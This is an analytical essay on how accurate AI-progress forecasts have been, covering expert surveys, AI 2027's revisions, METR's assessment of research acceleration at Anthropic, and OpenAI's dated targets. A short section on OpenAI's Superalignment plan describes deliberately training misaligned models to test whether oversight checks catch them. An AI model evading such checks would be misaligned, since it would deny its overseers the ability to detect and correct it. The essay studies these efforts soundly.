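It is too early to judge forecasts of when machines will reach human level, but one forecast from the December 2024 survey has already failed. The more than 1,000 researchers who took part gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by 2024.

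AI solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results on 6 October and referred to future releases. By then AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, was proved with AI in November.

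The median was therefore 28 years too late. Mullins's 30% rule would have allowed an error of about nine years on a forecast with this horizon. A median of 2054 leaves some chance of an early success, so one solved problem could have been a fluke, but it can't be a fluke that two Millennium problems were solved within three months, on top of hundreds of other open problems.

Better-informed forecasters did only somewhat better. In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that makes repeated forecasts about AI, gave AI a 20% chance of substantially helping to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 60% for a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, an estimate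 he now calls "woefully off". In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. They were right, but the people who tried still erred in a consistent direction. Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to AI, because a system can check a proof far more easily than a business plan. As with chess, success in mathematics is weaker evidence about how AI will do at other human work.

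### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

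By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what then happened:

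| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four of these outcomes, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one serious mistake that affected four forecasts. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

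The same tournament's forecasts for climate technology were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The participants expected too little from software and too much from industrial plants, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors. This pattern fits the gap between computing and hardware in the older studies, although two climate technologies are a small sample.

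The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results alone don't show that specialists forecast better than generalists.

Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than the rule. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

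Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk by 2100, so we can't use the scores to judge whose long-range views to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed these risks for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

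### LEAP and forecasts since 2025

The institute also runs LEAP, which had 339 experts when it published its first results in November 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose, at the end of 2030, a "rapid" progress scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In an early headline finding, *Introducing LEAP* misleadingly presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave to the scenario itself. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid anyway, would answer 25%.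 The institute later corrected its description.

LEAP's questions about measured quantities are more useful. In spring 2026 it asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best system's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that already exceeded these forecasts.

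In 2022, the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. Their views later changed considerably, and they came to expect an eight-hour horizon by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030.

Todd checked his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. The main results were:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
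| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon (80% reliability) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

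Todd had forecast higher scores on the two tests than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. He had not expected a FrontierMath score like September's until 2030. His median forecast for revenue across the leading companies by the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high.

Company leaders' forecasts were surprisingly accurate in his comparison, though slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress, and its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress ran at 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

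The executives would score worse under a stricter standard. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as misses Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site is anonymous and collects only the most publicized predictions, so its score of one hit in five is weak evidence about executives in general. But by Luu's strict standard, a prediction that comes true a year late is still a miss. Todd's rule of thumb also comes from short forecasts over 18 months, so we don't know whether an executive's "five years" should be read as five to fifteen.

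### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd's main explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters did not know whether this would last. Many of his own early forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

Such a compromise can be badly wrong when growth is exponential. Suppose a quantity used to double every seven months and has recently begun to double every four. Over the next 28 months it would grow 16-fold on the old trend and 128-fold on the new one. A forecaster who averages the two doubling times to get five and a half months would predict 34-fold growth. If the new trend holds, that forecast will be too low by a factor of nearly four.

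This was a reasonable bet in early 2025, since many short bursts of progress fade, but it was harder to defend a year later. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025, but LEAP's time horizon forecasts were still too low in spring 2026. He also thinks he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further.

Another mistake was to assume that test scores rise in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. If the first doubling takes six months, a straight line from 4% reaches 12% two years later, while continued doubling reaches 64%. Growth has to slow as the score approaches 100%, but by then the straight-line forecast is already far too low.

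In mathematics, Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

People who avoided these mistakes could forecast fairly well, at least over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey was mostly about right for tests related to AI research. These respondents tended to expect human-level AI by about 2040, sooner than most researchers did. Even some of the best forecasters overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the group's staff, both in the top 20 out of 413, did worst on questions where progress was slower than they had predicted. Underestimating AI progress is therefore common but not inevitable, and moving every forecast earlier could overcorrect.

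### Benchmarks and the economy

The strongest reason for caution is that forecasts about the wider economy have been much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Tests have clear questions and answers that a computer can mark, whereas much of a job consists of working out what the question is, so an AI could do very well on every test in Todd's table and still be unable to replace an office manager.

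But predicting that the economy will carry on as before takes less skill, and a rule that assumes no change would have succeeded too. The economic data also measure adoption, which can lag years behind AI's capabilities. Revenue of $100 billion a year far exceeded expectations, yet it is only about 0.3% of US GDP. AI companies could therefore grow much faster than forecast without visibly affecting national statistics.

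The record so far supports earlier dates for what AI can do in a demonstration more than for AI doing most people's jobs. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 will test the dates for jobs more directly. Its median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2%, while some industry leaders expect overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20%. At least one of these forecasts will be badly wrong, and a 25-year roadmap will still have more than twenty years left when the results are known.

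## AI 2027 and its revisions

Most surveys ask for the date of one event at a time. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a story that dates a whole chain of events, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain gets from unreliable assistants to superintelligence in under three years. The main links in the chain are:

| Stage | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|
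| AI agents that write code and do research, but often bungle tasks | Mid-2025 |
| The world's largest data centres, for a model with about 200 times GPT-4's training computation | Late 2025 |
| AI starts to automate coding at AI companies | Early 2026 |
| AI codes better than the best human engineers | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | September 2027 |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 |

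Automated coders let researchers run more experiments. Once AI can also choose experiments well (a skill the group calls research taste), recursive self-improvement begins.

The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had some credibility as a forecaster. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a similar scenario that correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

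### Why 2027 was not the median

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" as a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027. But 2027 was only the group's most likely single year, and in November 2025 they added a note to the website to clarify this.

The most likely year can come well before the median when a long delay is possible. Suppose someone gives an event an 8% chance of happening before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

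Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up the story, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". The others had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning a one-in-five chance that things go at least that quickly.

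Writing a scenario step by step also tends to make it too fast. For example, a scenario might have five consecutive steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will get a total of 15 months. But the chance that all five steps go that quickly is only about 8%, and the average total is 33 months.

### Grading the scenario

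In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion about two months later, in June, but OpenAI took about six months, until October. The multiplier is therefore roughly a third.

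Other measures gave very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the group had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, achieving less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

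The overall figure of 65% also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. A more serious problem for the scenario is that AI's boost to AI research, on which every later stage depends, was at about 17% of the predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this is mainly because they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025.

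In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, it would start at about 32 months and end at about 51, or run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

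By July they had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench result. But by then revenue at the leading AI companies was also ahead of the scenario. The clearest miss was the prediction that China would merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026.

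### A year of revised forecasts

In December 2025 the group also published the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI automates first coding and then research taste, and then speeds up its own development. It predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The milestone here is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two members' medians for it then moved as follows:

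| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

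The time horizon is a shaky basis for such precise dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that of the 170 tasks behind it, 66 take a person no more than 30 seconds and only seven come from the set of AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (for tasks it completes half the time), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is about the same as the previous best model's horizon, while the high end is well above the 40 hours Cotra gave in January as an optimistic figure for the end of the year.

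The group accepted part of this criticism. In August it said that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full coding automation, or whether any finite one would. It now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that the speed added by AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a fixed rate.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

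The forecast date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would move the date up to November 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date to about May 2029. Kokotajlo was encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him similar dates, but the group admits it may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed its existing views.

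### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In the group's next update, in November, every author moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. That is a harder milestone than an automated coder, for which Lifland's median had been 2030 three months earlier. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

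METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about fifteen employees. It took no payment from Anthropic except free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team could also examine results for Anthropic's unreleased models.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Around October 2025, the yearly rise in the score of Anthropic's models increased from about 15 points to about 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. METR estimates that the score began rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

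That interval leaves out the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. The tests also mostly have clear answers, so the index may not reflect progress on messier work.

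METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess and most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

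An outsider has therefore judged Anthropic's progress, which is rare for AI milestones, but readers can't check the judgement. Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

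### From a 1.7-fold speed-up to 2027

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and attributing 80% of it to AI gives a factor of 1.72. If the causes multiply instead of adding, starting from METR's rounded figure of 2 gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

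The AI speed-up is too uncertain for its second decimal place to mean much. With the same 80% and METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the speed-up is between 1.24 and 2.6. With the estimate that includes other companies' models, it is 1.32.

A speed-up of 1.7 was about five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario. It was also a bad surprise for the AI Futures Model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

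| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
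| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of these methods use data from the same company about the same year. The last method is especially suspect. If the group ran Kokotajlo's version 10,000 times, it would have to discard more than 9,600 runs that did not fit the new estimate. In the remaining runs, AI was unusually good at research early on. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

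A model that assigned a 4% probability to what happened was probably wrong somewhere, though the miss may have been bad luck. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and asked readers to point out errors.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from better software and more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra had no part in METR's investigation and did not see the redacted material.

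Better software in turn requires both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so software that improves two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore estimates a labour speed-up of about 10, with wide uncertainty, which is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

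Karthik Tadepalli initially accepted METR's findings and published an explainer that largely confirmed them. He explains why he changed his mind in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Even a sevenfold speed-up of research by AI seems implausible to him, because it would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. The 98% figure assumes that research speed rises with the square root of headcount, so working seven times as fast would take 49 times as many people.

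When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10 to 12% faster. The true figure for Anthropic could be a good deal higher, because this estimate excludes what GPT-5.2 was already contributing and comes from a different company. Still, asking about a trade is probably better than asking people to pick a multiple. METR (2026) warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing. Lifland and colleagues also concede that self-reports may be too high.

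Tadepalli's other main explanation is that Anthropic bought much more computation for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in experimental computation. In one model, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computation would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for everything else. Part of the extra computation would still be an indirect effect of AI, since a company has more reason to pay for experiments when its researchers can run more of them. The cause matters for forecasting because Anthropic can't keep increasing its spending on chips above trend forever, whereas AI that makes AI research faster could keep compounding.

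He also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up on public tests, although its reported results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. DeepMind's progress would be hard to explain if AI-driven research already decided who was ahead, unless DeepMind has also been hiding something.

His most important objection for a roadmap to AGI concerns the step from automating AI research to outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks. The November update gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will reach that level before 2028. But a superhuman AI researcher might still need data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms that it can't produce by experimenting on computers. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change the mind of anyone who expected progress to stall after that stage.

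Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is less sceptical. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he finds it strange that people were surprised, because the companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

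METR's report is good evidence that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, and fairly good evidence that AI is an important cause. It is much weaker evidence for a particular year.

### What this means for a 25-year date

Three of the group's last four revisions moved the dates closer. That alone doesn't show that its members are too slow to change their minds, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least three out of four would go in the same direction more than half the time. The size of the revisions matters more. A forecast that can move by more than two years in three months should not be the only basis for a decision about 2027 or 2030.

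Such swings matter less for 2051, because a date that moves from 2032 to 2027 was inside the 25 years all along. But the group disagreed far more about the chance of a date after 2051 than its medians suggest. These were its August forecasts for an automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
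| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three worked together and used the same model. Their early dates differed by five months, their medians by about two years, and their late dates by forty years. Lifland thus left a more than 10% chance that AI would not fully automate even coding by the end of 2051. Halstead cut the model's probability for 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly to allow for things nobody had thought of.

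METR's findings should reduce those probabilities for late dates, since research automation now appears to be working to some extent. Neither these findings nor a few more months of test scores can rule out an obstacle that only appears later.

Early dates also make the alignment part of a roadmap harder. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They want an industry pause, then an international agreement similar to their own plan to delay superintelligence. If they are right about 2027, a roadmap that leaves the main alignment work until the 2030s schedules it too late.

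## OpenAI's dated targets for automated research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The company dissolved the team ten months later. In October 2025, it set new target dates of September 2026 for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

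### The Superalignment plan

Companies commonly train chatbots by having people rate a model's answers and rewarding the model for highly rated ones. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. A person can judge a summary of a news article, but not a million lines of code from a system far smarter than any programmer. OpenAI therefore concluded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that its existing methods would not scale to superintelligence.

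The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They did not plan to align a superintelligence themselves. They wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it align a somewhat more capable system, which would help to align the next. The first researcher had to be trustworthy, as AXRP's *24* (2023), an interview with Leike, makes clear. The plan for making it so had three parts:

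1. Use AI to help people evaluate work they can't evaluate alone, and study how models behave on tasks that nobody supervised.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks catch them.

Without the last part, a clean result could mean either that the model is aligned or that the checks don't work.

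A process in which each AI system aligns its successor can still fail at any step. If each generation has a 95% chance of properly aligning the next, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that ten generations all succeed is only about 60%. The odds would improve if each system were better at alignment research than the one before.

OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This was the goal's one great strength as a milestone, because the company could not simply declare success itself. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success, but it gave no probability.

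### What the team published

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues, used a weak AI supervising a strong one as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The researchers trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a task and had it label new examples, including many it got wrong. They then trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 could have learned to copy the mistakes, but it usually did better than its teacher. The paper measured how much better as a share of the possible improvement:

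share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is GPT-4's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and GPT-4 scores 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also favored its own confident answers. But it recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task much closer to alignment.

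Aligning a real superintelligence could be even harder, because human mistakes may be easy to imitate for a system trained on human writing, while a small model's mistakes are probably difficult for GPT-4 to imitate.

Former members published more work after the team dissolved. One paper described a model trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human contractors 63% of the time. Another described 16 million patterns found in GPT-4's internal activity, some of which people could interpret. These were useful results on the first two parts of the plan, but still a long way from an automated alignment researcher.

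### The promised computing power

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If that total then grew 3.75-fold a year, the rate implied by Genewein and colleagues' growth rates for spending and chips, a fixed amount equal to 20% of it in 2023 would be about 5% a year later and 0.1% after four years.

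In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that its computing budget had never come close to that 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He had his own reasons to leave, since he had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman six months earlier. OpenAI then moved the team's remaining members to other research teams, and Leike went to Anthropic.

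This is good evidence about how reliably a company keeps its commitments to alignment research when the same computing power could go into products, but weak evidence about the method, which was tried for only ten of the planned 48 months with a fraction of the promised resources. The deadline, July 2027, hasn't passed yet.

### The research intern

OpenAI's next dates were for automating AI research in general. Altman called them "plausible" in a livestream, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that he also said the company might "totally fail". The dates were therefore targets, though Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information called them a "very specific prediction".

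On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its first target, an automated research intern. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This may be a little easier than what OpenAI described in 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the intern was then supposed to handle complete packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. But the difference may only reflect how a journalist paraphrased a livestream. Heaven (2026) had already mentioned the few-day tasks in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, so they were not a late change.

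The most quoted evidence is the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for every person at work. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) cautions that the number may sound like three additional researchers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) makes roughly that mistake by calling it three days of research output.

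Success rates are a more relevant measure, and they generally rose between January and July. But an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Most successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed some human help.

The definition, however, includes tasks that take a few days. Suppose a three-day task consists of four six-hour pieces, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each without help. It would finish the whole task unaided about 6% of the time. The agent could still be called an intern, because interns also need help and an intervention might be a one-line correction, but needing help that often would be a serious problem for an automated researcher.

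Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Although less direct, this is some of the more persuasive evidence, because researchers probably wouldn't stop asking colleagues for help unless the agents were giving them useful answers.

OpenAI probably does have something that deserves to be called an intern. But it chose the target, wrote the definition and graded the result, whereas METR assessed Anthropic's progress from outside. The judges of OpenAI's three targets compare as follows:

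| Target | Due | Who decides whether OpenAI met it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | OpenAI must convince outside researchers | Team dissolved in May 2024 |
| Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | No outside judge named | "Strong progress", according to OpenAI |

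### Can AI come up with a new method?

Unlike an intern, a researcher needs good ideas of its own to be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had trained a smaller model, Luna, after a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol had found training settings, chosen the chips and run the training script. That is impressive engineering, but it doesn't require inventing a better way to train models.

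The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly. It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to develop a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

In SDPO, a model tries a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message. The same model then re-evaluates its attempt with the feedback included, which helps identify where it should have written something different. Training makes the model more likely to make those better choices even without feedback.

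Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier work it had access to. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's improvement at a negligible 2% of SDPO's.

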